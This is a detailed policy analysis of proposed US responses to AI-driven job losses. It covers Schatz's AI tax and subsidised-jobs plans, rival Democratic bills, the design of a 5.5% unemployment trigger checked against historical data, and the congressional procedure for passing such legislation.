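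The other project tested eight programmes. According to MDRC's *Effects of the Subsidized and Transitional Employment Demonstration on Earnings*, nearly all of them raised employment and earnings in the short term, but only three raised employment through the end of the available data, which covered up to five years. MDRC also found that, after eight years, three of the seven programmes it could analyse had improved participants' earnings.

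Most people in these trials had much more trouble finding work than a typical office worker does. A temporary job would probably do less for a clerk with 20 years of experience, who already has references and a work history, but it could do more for a graduate who has neither.

The broadest evidence is less favourable to government jobs. *What Works?* (2018), by the economists David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber, combined more than 200 studies of employment programmes worldwide. On average, the programmes raised participants' chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points in the first year after completion and about 9 points after more than two years. Training programmes and subsidies to private employers produced much of the later gain. Public-sector jobs had effects close to zero or slightly negative at every stage.

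This is a good reason not to use temporary government posts as a substitute for training. It is a weaker reason to reject them altogether, since they give workers an income and the public a service while they last. It doesn't apply to permanent posts, which people do not have to leave. Card and colleagues also found that employment programmes tend to work better for people who join during a recession, which supports expanding them when unemployment is high.

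### Casar's Work Protection Administration

Casar's AI tax would go further than a hiring subsidy by funding a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would share its initials with the New Deal's Works Progress Administration, which hired people directly and employed more than 3 million at its peak. Casar's agency would instead award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions, which would do the hiring.

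According to PolicyRisk, the grants would cover 17 areas of work, including childcare, education, health, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news. Each job would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to that of federal employees, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A person, rather than AI, would have to perform the job's main duties.

Competitive grants let officials reject projects that a city would have funded anyway, but they also favour governments whose staff write good applications. PolicyRisk's summary mentions no ban on replacing existing workers, and it describes the jobs as open to adults in general. Schatz's version would reserve the subsidy for displaced workers, so the insurer's former clerks would not compete with people who already had jobs.

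Casar would give priority to permanent posts. These jobs would not end suddenly, as CETA's did, but the programme would have to pay the salaries every year. His tax rates would rise and fall with unemployment, while the salaries would continue even after the rates fell. Schatz could use temporary posts in a recession and offer permanent ones only when a government agreed to take over the cost on a fixed date.

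Either approach would use up the tax money quickly. At $60,000 a job, the illustrative revenue range of $2 billion to $12 billion would pay for about 33,000 to 200,000 jobs, with nothing left for retraining. If 40% of those jobs would have existed anyway, the tax would create only 20,000 to 120,000 new ones. A retraining place costs less, at $34,300 a year, but trainees don't provide services such as childcare or school repairs while they train.

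### Would the jobs suit office workers?

A claims clerk could move fairly easily into a school office, a housing department or a team that handles benefit applications. The clerk would need training to build houses or care for a frail person, and might not want to do either kind of work. CETA offered plenty of office work, including clerical jobs in courthouses and police stations. Its early participants had similar backgrounds to regular government employees, and about three-quarters had at least 12 years of schooling.

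Governments can now buy the same AI systems as insurers, so a city that hired 50 former claims clerks to process permits might automate that work two years later. Casar's requirement that people do the main duties would help, but it could also mean paying a city to keep doing by hand work that software could do better. Safer jobs combine office skills with personal contact, such as helping older residents apply for benefits or coordinating home visits.

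Lippel, Miura and colleagues proposed government-funded jobs that people could do from home during the pandemic in *Creating a Digital Work Projects Administration* (2021). Such jobs would suit a laid-off office worker in a town with few public employers, although digital tasks are also among the easiest for AI to take over.

Many other posts would require a change of career. Casar would let the fund spend up to 20% of its money on training, and Booker would provide up to eight weeks of paid training before each new job. Eight weeks may be enough for a teaching assistant, but not for a nurse or an electrician. Better-paid workers might also keep looking rather than accept a pay cut. A clerk who earned $64,100 would take a cut of about $17,000 in a $47,000 post.

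Recent graduates have less to lose from a lower wage and more to gain from experience. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would fund "paid work that carries a credential", according to a statement by the civil rights leader Al Sharpton in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Kelly's office, 2026). A recognised qualification would help make up for the poor record of temporary public jobs, because participants would leave with something other employers value. Schatz could attach a qualification to every temporary post.

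### Are federal agencies hiring?

Requiring federal agencies to retrain people for agency jobs is at odds with the government's recent staffing policy. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, said in late 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined, a net loss of 249,000. An opinion piece in The Sling, which covers competition policy, says the government eliminated roughly 300,000 positions, which is closer to the number of departures than to the net loss.

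Federal agencies are still recruiting. In December 2025 the administration announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists, which could suit some laid-off programmers. But an October 2025 executive order required most agencies to get a hiring committee's approval before filling a vacancy, and nothing suggests a return to large-scale recruitment in 2026. The Labor Department, which would run Casar's programme and probably much of Schatz's, could also shrink. The White House's *The President’s 2027 Budget* requests $9.9 billion for it, 25.9% less than in 2026.

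At the 2025 rate of hiring, reserving a tenth of new federal jobs for displaced workers would provide 6,800 places a year. If agencies also had to pay for the training from shrinking budgets, they would have a reason to offer as few places as possible. Booker's bill would reimburse federal agencies for the full cost of employing each participant for up to three years. Schatz could adopt the same rule. He could also require agencies to identify a vacancy before enrolling anyone, so that nobody spent a year training for a job that did not exist.

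## Setting the unemployment trigger and the response it starts

Schatz's second bill would change how federal agencies make decisions once unemployment "exceeds 5.5% for two quarters". It would not pay, train or hire anyone. If that rule had existed since 1948, it would have triggered a response 12 times, usually about a year after a recession began, and one response would have lasted more than 13 years.

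### Who counts as unemployed

The official rate comes from a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. It is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or counts as unemployed. According to Ballotpedia's *United States unemployment rate*, people count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks. People waiting for an employer to recall them from a temporary layoff also count. The figures leave out anyone under 16, people in institutions such as prisons and care homes, and active-duty members of the armed forces, according to DatasetIQ.

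The definition of unemployment misses many people who have lost work. Suppose an insurer lays off 100 claims clerks. Six months later, 45 have full-time jobs, 15 work part-time but want more hours, 10 have given up looking, 5 have retired and 25 are still searching. Only the 25 who are still searching count as unemployed.

The unemployment rate can fall even when fewer people are working. Seasonally adjusted figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show that employment fell by about 920,000 between January and July 2026. The rate still fell, from 4.3% to 4.1%, because the labour force shrank by almost 1.4 million. Survey error, retirement and lower immigration may explain some of this, and employment had recovered by October.

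### Two ways to read "two quarters"

The most natural reading is that the average unemployment rate must be above 5.5% in each of two consecutive quarters. A stricter reading is that the rate must be above 5.5% in every month of both quarters. If the monthly rates in a quarter were 5.4%, 5.7% and 5.8%, the average would be 5.6%, so the quarter would count under the first reading but not the second.

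The bill should also specify whether to use seasonally adjusted figures, which remove regular changes such as the end of Christmas hiring. In January 2026 the adjusted rate was 4.3%, while the unadjusted rate from the Bureau of Labor Statistics was 4.7%. The adjusted rate is better because a normal winter rise in unemployment could otherwise help start the response.

Even a missing month could cause a dispute. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation* (2026) notes that the federal shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey, so the fourth quarter has only two monthly rates. Their average is easy to calculate, but nobody could say whether the rate had passed a threshold in all three months.

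### How the rule would have worked since 1948

The monthly figures begin in 1948 and range from 2.5% in May 1953 to 14.8% in April 2020, according to *Historical Unemployment Rates in the United States Since 1948*. The table applies the first reading to the adjusted rates and rounds each quarterly average to one decimal place. Schatz's office gave no rule for ending the response, so the response is assumed to end after the first quarter at or below 5.5%. The recession dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private organisation that dates American recessions. The delay runs to the end of the second quarter above 5.5%.

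| Response starts after | Response ends after | Recession began | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 1949 | Q3 1950 | November 1948 | 10 months |
| Q3 1954 | Q4 1954 | July 1953 | 14 months |
| Q2 1958 | Q2 1959 | August 1957 | 10 months |
| Q1 1961 | Q2 1962 | April 1960 | 11 months |
| Q2 1963 | Q3 1963 | No new recession | – |
| Q1 1971 | Q4 1972 | December 1969 | 15 months |
| Q4 1974 | Q2 1988 | November 1973 | 13 months |
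| Q4 1990 | Q1 1995 | July 1990 | 5 months |
| Q3 1995 | Q1 1996 | No new recession | – |
| Q2 2002 | Q3 2004 | March 2001 | 15 months |
| Q4 2008 | Q1 2015 | December 2007 | 12 months |
| Q3 2020 | Q3 2021 | February 2020 | 7 months |

Ten of the 12 starts followed a recession, with an average delay of about 11 months. In six of those ten, the recession was already over. The response could still have helped in those cases, because unemployment often stays high long after growth resumes, but it would have missed the months when employers were cutting jobs fastest.

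The other two starts, in 1963 and 1995, came when the rate dipped to 5.5% and then rose slightly. Both were interruptions in the recovery from an earlier recession. If the rule ended a response only after two consecutive quarters at or below 5.5%, neither start would have happened, because the earlier response would still have been running.

Under the stricter monthly reading, four of the responses would have started three months later. One of them, the response to the 1973 recession, would have begun after March 1975, when unemployment had already reached 8.6%. The average for the last quarter of 2001 was exactly 5.5%, so a rule that said "at least 5.5%" instead of "exceeds" would have started the next response three months sooner.

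The response would have been in force for about 33 of the past 79 years. More than 13 of those years come from a single response, which would have lasted from the end of 1974 to the middle of 1988 because unemployment took that long to average 5.5% or less for a quarter. An unemployment rate that is an emergency in one decade can be normal in another, and a fixed threshold does not adjust for that.

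### How far away 5.5% is now

The adjusted unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026, 1.4 percentage points below the 5.5% threshold. In a labour force of 170.7 million, about 2.3 million more people would have to be unemployed for the rate to reach it. The unadjusted rate fell slightly in November, so the gap has probably not narrowed since.

An ordinary recession could close that gap quickly. In 2008 the unemployment rate rose by 1.5 points between April and October. But even if Schatz's bill were already law, the last quarter of 2026 would almost certainly not count toward the trigger, because December's rate would have to be above 8%. The response could start in July 2027 at the earliest.

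### Faster triggers

The best-known alternative is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed as a way to start payments to households early in a recession. It signals a recession when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average of the previous year. From October's level, a three-month average of about 4.6% would meet that threshold.

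Wyden's 2025 bill to reform unemployment insurance would have given people 13 extra weeks of benefits if the Sahm test were met, or if the three-month average reached 5.5% nationally or in their state, according to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Sen. Bennet's office. The table shows when each test would have been met in recent years.

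| Recession began | Sahm test | Three-month average of at least 5.5% | Two quarters above 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2001 | June 2001 | December 2001 | June 2002 |
| December 2007 | February 2008 | July 2008 | December 2008 |
| February 2020 | April 2020 | April 2020 | September 2020 |
| No recession | July 2024 | Not met | Not met |

The Sahm rule is much faster, but it gave a false alarm in 2024. Unemployment had risen partly because more people, including recent immigrants, were looking for work, rather than because employers were cutting jobs. The rule only measures increases, so it also stops signaling once unemployment has been high for a year, which makes it useful for starting a response but not for deciding when to end one.

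The existing federal trigger is slower and more complicated. Most states pay regular unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits programme can add 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high. Its basic test uses the insured unemployment rate, which is based on the number of people receiving benefits. That rate must be at least 5% and at least 20% higher than in the same 13-week periods of the previous two years. States can also choose a test based on the total unemployment rate. Its three-month average must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years.

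The comparison with earlier years can cut off help during a long slump. If a state's insured rate averaged 5.2% for two years and then rose to 5.8%, the state would fail the basic test because the increase was only about 12%, even though unemployment had worsened. Congress once let states compare with a third year to avoid this, but that option expired at the end of 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* report for the 113th Congress.

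Extended Benefits also failed to start promptly in the pandemic. New claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. Yet on 10 April 2020 Extended Benefits were not active in any state, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2020). Congress had to create three emergency programmes instead. The strongest practical case for automatic rules is that Congress does not always keep benefits going when they are needed. It acted quickly in 2020, but after the 2008 crisis it let expanded benefits lapse while unemployment was near 10%, as Sen. Bennet's office (2024) points out.

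### Wyden's October 2026 bill

Wyden's new draft, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), rewrites the triggers for extended benefits in section 202 and the number of weeks of benefits in section 203. The 2025 version provided 13 weeks at 5.5% unemployment, 26 at 6.5%, 39 at 7.5% and 52 at 8.5%. Blake reports that the new bill has the same top threshold of 8.5%, and the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the bill builds on the 2025 version, so the lower thresholds are probably unchanged.

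Blake compares the 52 weeks with the current maximum of 26, which suggests that benefits would last twice as long. In the 2025 version, the 52 weeks came on top of the 26 regular weeks, for a total of 78.

The draft would also make every state offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits by January 2028. The weekly payment would be 75% of average weekly pay in the worker's highest-paid recent quarter, up to a state maximum of at least two-thirds of the state's average wage. A claims clerk on $64,100 a year would get about $925 a week, if the state's maximum allowed it.

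The bill adds a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the normal system, such as gig workers. The 2025 version set it at $250 a week for up to 26 weeks and included people looking for their first job. A separate programme, Transition Wages, would support workers displaced by technology while they retrained. Blake mentions both 26 extra weeks of support and, citing Roll Call, income support lasting up to two years. Administrators of Transition Wages would have to decide whether technology caused a job loss, which the rest of the bill doesn't require.

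The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, objects that the extent of AI job losses is unknown and that Wyden is reviving a pandemic programme that paid people outside the normal system. Fraud is a fair worry, since Congress's auditors estimated that the pandemic unemployment programmes lost at least $100 billion to it. But those programmes were set up in a few weeks with weak checks, which is a reason to build the system before anyone needs it.

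Schatz's trigger is slower than the one in Wyden's bill. It also has only one level, unlike Wyden's, so the response would be the same at 5.6% unemployment as at 10%. Casar's tax is also more gradual than Schatz's plan, since its rates rise with unemployment.

### When the trigger gets it wrong

GovAI says Congress could overreact to fears of AI job losses and waste money, or prepare too little and leave workers without support. Schatz's trigger could lead to both mistakes.

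The response would certainly start in recessions that had nothing to do with AI, as every earlier case in the table shows. That is a problem if the purpose is to respond only to AI, but a clerk who loses a job in a banking crisis has the same rent to pay as one who loses a job to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for reducing the harm of losing a job "for any reason". Equitable Growth says that workers need income support whether or not AI caused a disruption, and cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 37% of people said they could not cover a $400 purchase with cash or its equivalent.

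This reply is convincing for Schatz's second bill. The bill's response involves no new spending, and directing existing grants towards jobs makes sense in any recession. The reply would be less convincing if Congress later added a measure suited only to job losses caused by AI, such as limits on automation.

The other, more serious error is failing to respond when office jobs disappear. Office jobs could shrink for years while other jobs grew, as Axios reported in describing how white-collar jobs had fallen short of their earlier trend, and the national rate might barely move. If half of laid-off office workers were looking for work at any one time, about 4.6 million of the country's 31.9 million white-collar jobs, or roughly one in seven, would have to disappear to raise unemployment from 4.1% to 5.5%. If firms stopped hiring graduates, and the graduates took jobs in cafés or went back to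 university, unemployment might never reach the trigger.

### Other measures

The employment rate, the share of adults who have a job, would take into account people who give up looking for work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), it fell from 59.9% to 59.2% between March 2025 and March 2026, equivalent to about 1.9 million fewer people with jobs, while the unemployment rate rose by only about 0.1 percentage points. However, the employment rate also falls as the population ages, and new population estimates in January 2026 affected the comparison.

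Economists often limit the effect of an ageing population by looking only at people aged 25 to 54, but that would leave out many of the young workers who seem to have been hurt most by AI so far. A rate for people aged 20 to 34 would suit Schatz's purpose better, although it would also fall if more of them became students, and it would still count a graduate working in a café as employed.

Using regional unemployment rates would help where job losses are concentrated. If 25,000 office workers became unemployed in a city with a labour force of 500,000, the local rate would rise by 5 percentage points and the national rate by less than 0.02. Wyden's 2025 bill allowed for this by using state as well as national figures. Schatz could apply a local trigger more easily to grants, which go to particular places, than to national regulations.

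Unemployment rates for individual occupations are unreliable, even though they seem the most direct measure of AI's effects. The monthly survey reaches roughly one household in 2,200, so an occupation with 300,000 workers would have only about 140 people in the sample. If two more of them lost their jobs, the occupation's rate would rise by more than a percentage point. The rates also leave out anyone who has never worked. Payroll records cover many more workers, but Congress would be relying on a private company's data to trigger a legal duty.

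Third Way would use automatic triggers that expand support when layoffs spike. Layoff figures are available quickly, but if AI's main effect so far is slower hiring, they would miss it.

Schatz could keep the national rate and add a second test. For example, the response could start if unemployment averaged more than 5.5% for one quarter, or if the employment rate for people aged 20 to 34 fell by two percentage points within a year. The first test would have started the response three months earlier in every recession in the table, and the second might detect a collapse in junior hiring. Drafters should check the second test against past data before choosing its threshold, because it could give false alarms.

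### What agencies would have to do

"Whole of government" is a political phrase for a response that involves many departments. It has no fixed legal meaning. Axios reports only that agencies and policymakers would have to "prioritize employment impacts in their decisions", so the effect would depend on how much weight they gave employment.

Suppose two cities apply for the same $10 million road grant. The first project scores 85 out of 100 for its effect on traffic and would employ 80 people for a year. The second scores 70 and would employ 120. If the department gives the second project 100 points for jobs and the first 67, the first still wins by 83 points to 73 when jobs count for 10% of the total, but the second wins by 82 to 78 when they count for 40%. The second project wins only if jobs count for more than about 31%, so a department could say that it had considered employment and still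 make the same choices as before.

Congress distributes much federal grant money by formula, such as each state's highway money, and an agency can't redirect it to projects that employ more people unless the law changes the formula. Loan programmes are more flexible. In 2009, for example, Congress let the Small Business Administration guarantee up to 90% of some bank loans to small firms so that banks would keep lending in the recession. Schatz's bill could authorise a similar increase in guarantees in advance, though it would need money to cover defaults.

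A regulator giving priority to employment could delay a rule that would close factories, approve one that would help firms to hire, or slow the approval of driverless lorries. New regulations often take more than a year to write, while six of the 12 past responses would have lasted a year or less, so agencies would do better to prepare a list of possible changes before the trigger is met.

### Who could enforce the duty

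Federal agencies already have several duties to study the effects of their decisions. A court's power to act when an agency ignores one of these duties varies a great deal from one duty to another.

| Existing duty | What the agency must do | What a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 12866 (1993) | Weigh the costs and benefits of major rules, including effects on employment | Nothing, because the order creates no right to sue |
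| Unfunded Mandates Reform Act (1995) | Estimate the effect of very costly rules on jobs, where feasible | Order a missing estimate, but not cancel the rule because of it |
| Clean Air Act, section 321 | Keep evaluating job losses caused by the act | Very little, after a 2017 appeals court ruling |
| Regulatory Flexibility Act (1980) | Analyse the effect of rules on small businesses | Send a rule back to the agency if a small business sues |
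| National Environmental Policy Act (1970) | Study the environmental effects of major decisions | Send a decision back for a better study |

The Clean Air Act case is the closest warning for Schatz. The coal company Murray Energy sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to evaluate job losses, and a district judge ordered the agency to evaluate them. The appeals court reversed that order because the duty was too broad and open-ended for a court to enforce in that way. A court could easily reach the same conclusion about an instruction to "prioritize" employment.

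A clearer duty would require an agency to publish an estimate of how many jobs each large grant, loan or rule would create or eliminate, and to explain its decision whenever it chose an option with fewer jobs. A judge could check whether the agency had published this document and whether it had overlooked an obvious problem. As under the environmental law, an agency that did the study properly could still choose the option with fewer jobs.

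Somebody also has to be able to sue, which normally requires showing that a decision harmed them and that a court could remedy the harm. A laid-off clerk would struggle to prove that a different road grant would have led to a job. A city that narrowly lost the grant or a company facing an expensive new rule would have a stronger case. **In practice, the duty might help businesses fight regulations more often than it helped unemployed people.** Schatz could prevent that by barring lawsuits and having an inspector general report on compliance, but a determined administration could ignore the reports.

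Conflicts with an agency's other duties are harder to resolve. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. If Schatz's bill required the agency to put employment first, the bill would have to specify whether that requirement replaced the ban. In 2007 the Court ruled that a duty to protect endangered species applied only to actions an agency had discretion over, not to those another law required. Judges would probably read a general employment duty the same way, so it would influence close decisions but not override safety or pollution limits.

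The most important case is the Federal Reserve, which Congress has told to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices. Under Schatz's rule, the response would have been in force throughout 1980, when inflation was above 12% and unemployment above 6%. If the Fed had been required to put employment first, it could hardly have raised interest rates enough to bring inflation down. The outline does not say whether "policymakers" includes the Fed, and the bill should exempt it explicitly.

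### Ending the response

The bill also needs a rule for ending the response. Two consecutive quarters at or below 5.5% would be a sensible test, since it would have prevented the brief interruptions of the 1960s and 1990s. After two years, the response could also require a vote in Congress to continue, so that an emergency rule did not quietly become permanent, as it would have after 1974. But Congress might fail to agree while unemployment was still high, which is the problem an automatic trigger is meant to avoid. It would be safer to continue the response unless Congress voted to end it.

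Decisions already in progress when unemployment falls need a separate rule. Wyden's 2025 bill would have let people finish their extended benefits after the rate fell. Schatz could do the same for grants by using the rules in force on the day a city applied. Otherwise, a city could design a project around jobs and lose the money because unemployment fell from 5.6% to 5.5% before the department made its decision.

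## Getting the bills through Congress

To become law, each bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and then be signed by the president or survive a veto. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they will be four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need. Schatz could get around the 60-vote requirement for the tax and most of the spending, but not for the second bill's instructions to regulators. Whichever procedure he uses, Donald Trump will be able to veto either bill until January 2029.

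### Starting in the House

The Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House of Representatives. Schatz can still introduce his tax in the Senate, as Sanders and Kelly did with theirs. But if the Senate passed it as a separate bill, the House would normally send it back without voting on it.

Senators have two usual ways around this. An ally can introduce the same bill in the House, or the Senate can replace the text of an unrelated revenue bill that the House has already passed. The Senate used the second method for the Affordable Care Act, which began as a House bill on tax relief for service members buying homes.

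Schatz could also argue that the rule does not apply. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that a law creating a particular programme and raising money to support it is not a "bill for raising revenue" under the Constitution. But the House interprets its right to originate revenue bills more broadly than the courts do, so the argument would help more in a later lawsuit than in getting the bill passed.

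The House should be the easier chamber. Democrats will hold at least 258 of its 435 seats, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026), so they could lose 40 of their own members and still have the 218 votes for a majority. But Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has already introduced a House AI tax and jobs bill with fellow Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California. He has little reason to drop it for a senator's version.

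### The tax committee

Senate tax bills go to the Finance Committee, and Schatz is not a member. Capitol Releases' list of members for the current Congress does not include him. Bloomberg Law's *Sanders Joins New Democrats on Senate Finance This Congress* (2025) lists the five Democrats who joined in 2025, and he is not among them. He could ask for a seat when the party makes its assignments for the new Congress.

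Four senators with competing plans do sit on the committee: Wyden, Warren, Sanders and Warner. As its top Democrat, Wyden is in line to become chairman, who decides which bills the committee takes up.

Schatz sits on the Appropriations Committee, according to his office. That committee writes the annual spending bills, which Congress has to pass in some form to keep the government open. It can't create an AI tax, but it could put more money into existing job centres or a small trial of subsidised jobs. Those bills also need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, but adding a few hundred million dollars to a large spending bill is much easier than passing a new tax on its own.

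The second bill would probably go to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which oversees how federal agencies work, so a different chairman would handle it, possibly on a different timetable.

### The 60-vote requirement

A minority of senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 votes, and Democrats will have 56 seats, so Schatz would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported him.

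Democrats would need 51 votes of their own to change this rule, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans. They could lose five members of their caucus and still reach 51. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) lists four members who publicly oppose abolishing the filibuster: John Fetterman, Jacky Rosen, Mark Warner and Angus King. Two more opponents would be enough to keep it. Others are undecided or wary, including Andy Kim of New Jersey, who has called a rules change a "double-edged sword".

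The party's leadership election made a quick change to the filibuster less likely. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to end it, lost to Chuck Schumer by 38 votes to 12. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Schumer has refused to commit either way since the midterms.

A smaller reform might help a bill with Republican supporters. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, have proposed letting bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. Their package needs 67 votes, and they want the Senate to decide before Daines retires in January.

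### What would fit into reconciliation

Budget reconciliation lets certain tax and spending bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution directing particular committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The committees then write their parts of the bill. The Senate limits debate on the combined bill to 20 hours, so senators cannot filibuster it.

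The main limit is the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The parliamentarian, the Senate's adviser on procedure, recommends whether the objection is valid. Keeping a provision that breaks the rule takes 60 votes.

| Part of Schatz's plan | Would it fit? | Reason |
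|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI revenue | Yes | It raises money directly |
| Retraining, stipends and health benefits | Probably | They cost money, but must not add to deficits in later years |
| Subsidies for state and local jobs | Probably | Rules on how governments use the money could stay if they are closely tied to the grants |
| Duty on agencies to retrain workers for their own jobs | Doubtful | Much of it changes staffing rules, not spending |
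| Instructions to regulators and grant programmes above 5.5% unemployment | Probably not | They redirect decisions and have little direct effect on the budget |

The tax itself has a strong precedent in the 1% tax on share buybacks, also a non-deductible excise, which Congress passed through reconciliation in 2022.

The spending needs more careful drafting, because a provision also breaks the Byrd rule if it adds to deficits after the years the bill covers, usually ten. The test applies separately to each part, or title, of the bill. Suppose the tax raises $8 billion in the eleventh year and the programme costs $8 billion. If both are in the Finance Committee's title, they cancel out. But if the Senate's labour committee writes the training programme in its own title, the tax does not offset its cost, and an opponent could have the programme removed. Schatz could end the spending after ten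 years, or build the programme on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which the Finance Committee already oversees.

The second bill has a much weaker case for using reconciliation. In 2021 the parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage did not belong in a reconciliation bill, although the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that it would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. An instruction to "prioritize" employment would have a far smaller and less certain effect on the budget.

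Schatz could replace the instruction with money, such as an extra $5 billion in construction grants whenever unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Because that would change spending, it would probably qualify for reconciliation, but it would be a different policy and need funding. Tying a rule to money also does not guarantee votes. In 2025 Senate Republicans attached limits on state AI laws to federal broadband funding in their reconciliation bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove them.

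Democrats would also have to choose what to put in the bill. Mesa reports that Schumer's plan for his first 100 days includes health care and rolling back tariffs. Democrats would have only five votes to spare, so a few moderates who disliked an AI tax could insist on leaving it out.

### The president's veto

The president can still veto a reconciliation bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. On the current counts, Democrats would be 11 short in the Senate and up to 32 short in the House.

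Trump would be hard to persuade. In a social media post on 31 August, he said that communities should oppose data centres only if they want "to end up being backwards and poor", and that more of them would bring lower taxes and more jobs. Although the post was about data centres rather than a tax on AI sales, Rohit Kumar of the accounting firm PwC told Leddy that he expected it to make Republicans in Congress "think twice" about taxing AI. Kumar also said he was "not hearing anything" from them on the subject.

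The tax therefore has little chance before 2029, and even then Democrats would need a willing president and majorities in both chambers. In the next two years, Schatz could still draft a bill with rates and definitions, then ask Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation to estimate how much the tax would raise. Hearings would show which companies and unions support it.

### What the whip can do

Senate Democrats unanimously elected Schatz majority whip on 1 December, making him the second-highest-ranking Democrat in the Senate. The whip gauges support, tracks votes and keeps senators informed and aligned, according to Maui Now's *Schatz unanimously elected Majority Whip for 120th Congress* (2026).

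A whip learns early which colleagues object to a bill and what might change their minds. Schatz could use that knowledge to adjust his tax bill before introducing it, and other senators may want to stay on good terms with him. But a whip can't order anyone to vote for a bill. The majority leader decides what reaches the floor, and the committee chairmen decide what their committees consider.

The new post could make it harder for Schatz to promote his own plan, because a whip has to find votes for whatever the leadership brings forward, which could be a rival's bill. Schumer has already cosponsored Wyden's unemployment benefits bill. Stanton's full list of Schumer's leadership team also includes Warren, Sanders, Warner and Booker, who all have their own AI tax or jobs proposals.

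Schatz has not publicly listed AI and jobs among his aims as whip. In his statement after the election, he promised to lower costs for Hawaii's families and bring home the state's share of federal money. That message was for voters at home, so it doesn't show that he has dropped the bills. But his most prominent work on AI this autumn was about safety.

Other Democrats are also putting safety first. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates for leader in November, asking for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggesting a select committee on AI. The letter, released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026), warns that AI is eliminating entry-level jobs for young people, but proposes neither a tax nor a retraining programme.

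### Rival Democratic plans

The competing Democratic plans may be a bigger threat to Schatz's tax than Republican opposition, at least until 2029. A party with five votes to spare is unlikely to pass several taxes on the same industry. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York would go much further than a tax and halt the construction of data centres until Congress regulates AI. Representative Ro Khanna of California has proposed letting communities block data centres that do not invest in the area.

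Schatz's best chance may be to combine his spending plans with someone else's tax. When Wyden announced the data-centre tax in August, his office had not decided how to spend the revenue, according to NOTUS. Schatz had a list of programmes but no published tax rate, so Wyden's tax could have funded them. But by October, Wyden was promoting the data-centre proposals alongside his own programme for displaced workers, which might use the same money.

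Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and Sean O'Brien, president of the Teamsters, have supported Senator Mark Kelly's bill in statements published by his office. Weingarten praised its "Big Tech tax", while O'Brien praised its protections for workers and did not mention the tax. Schatz's public jobs might appeal to unions that represent government employees, as long as the bill stopped cities from replacing union members with subsidised workers.

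### Republicans, companies and tax analysts

Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, opposes taxing AI because he expects a tax to slow development and send it abroad. Hawley is the most promising Republican. He told Roll Call that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad", but did not promise to vote for a new excise. He also said that working people should have a say in how employers adopt AI and whether data centres come to their towns.

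Kumar also named Hawley and Bernie Moreno of Ohio as Republicans who are more open to raising corporate taxes. If both of them and every Democrat supported Schatz's bill, it would have 58 votes, two fewer than it needs.

The AI companies also disagree with each other. Amodei wrote in January that the extreme inequality AI could cause would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds". He also warned billionaires that if they did not support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". An executive who wants to help design the tax is easier to work with than one who opposes any tax, but Amodei might still fight Schatz over the rate, the brackets or the lost deduction.

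Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely and that AI had affected jobs less than he had expected. Altman has an interest in calming such fears, but national employment figures so far partly support his view. His remarks make it harder to argue that a new tax is urgent. Muresianu, of the Tax Foundation, told Roll Call that the worst predictions had not come true and that this should move the debate back towards ordinary tax principles.

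Some analysts would rather raise taxes on capital in general, as the Bipartisan Policy Center suggests. This could be easier to pass, because it would not require Congress to define an AI company and might attract Republicans like Hawley and Moreno. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2024 that raising the corporate tax rate by one percentage point would bring in more than $10 billion a year, close to the highest illustrative figure for Schatz's tax. But manufacturers and retailers would help pay for a problem they may have done little to cause, and they have many lobbyists who could oppose the increase.

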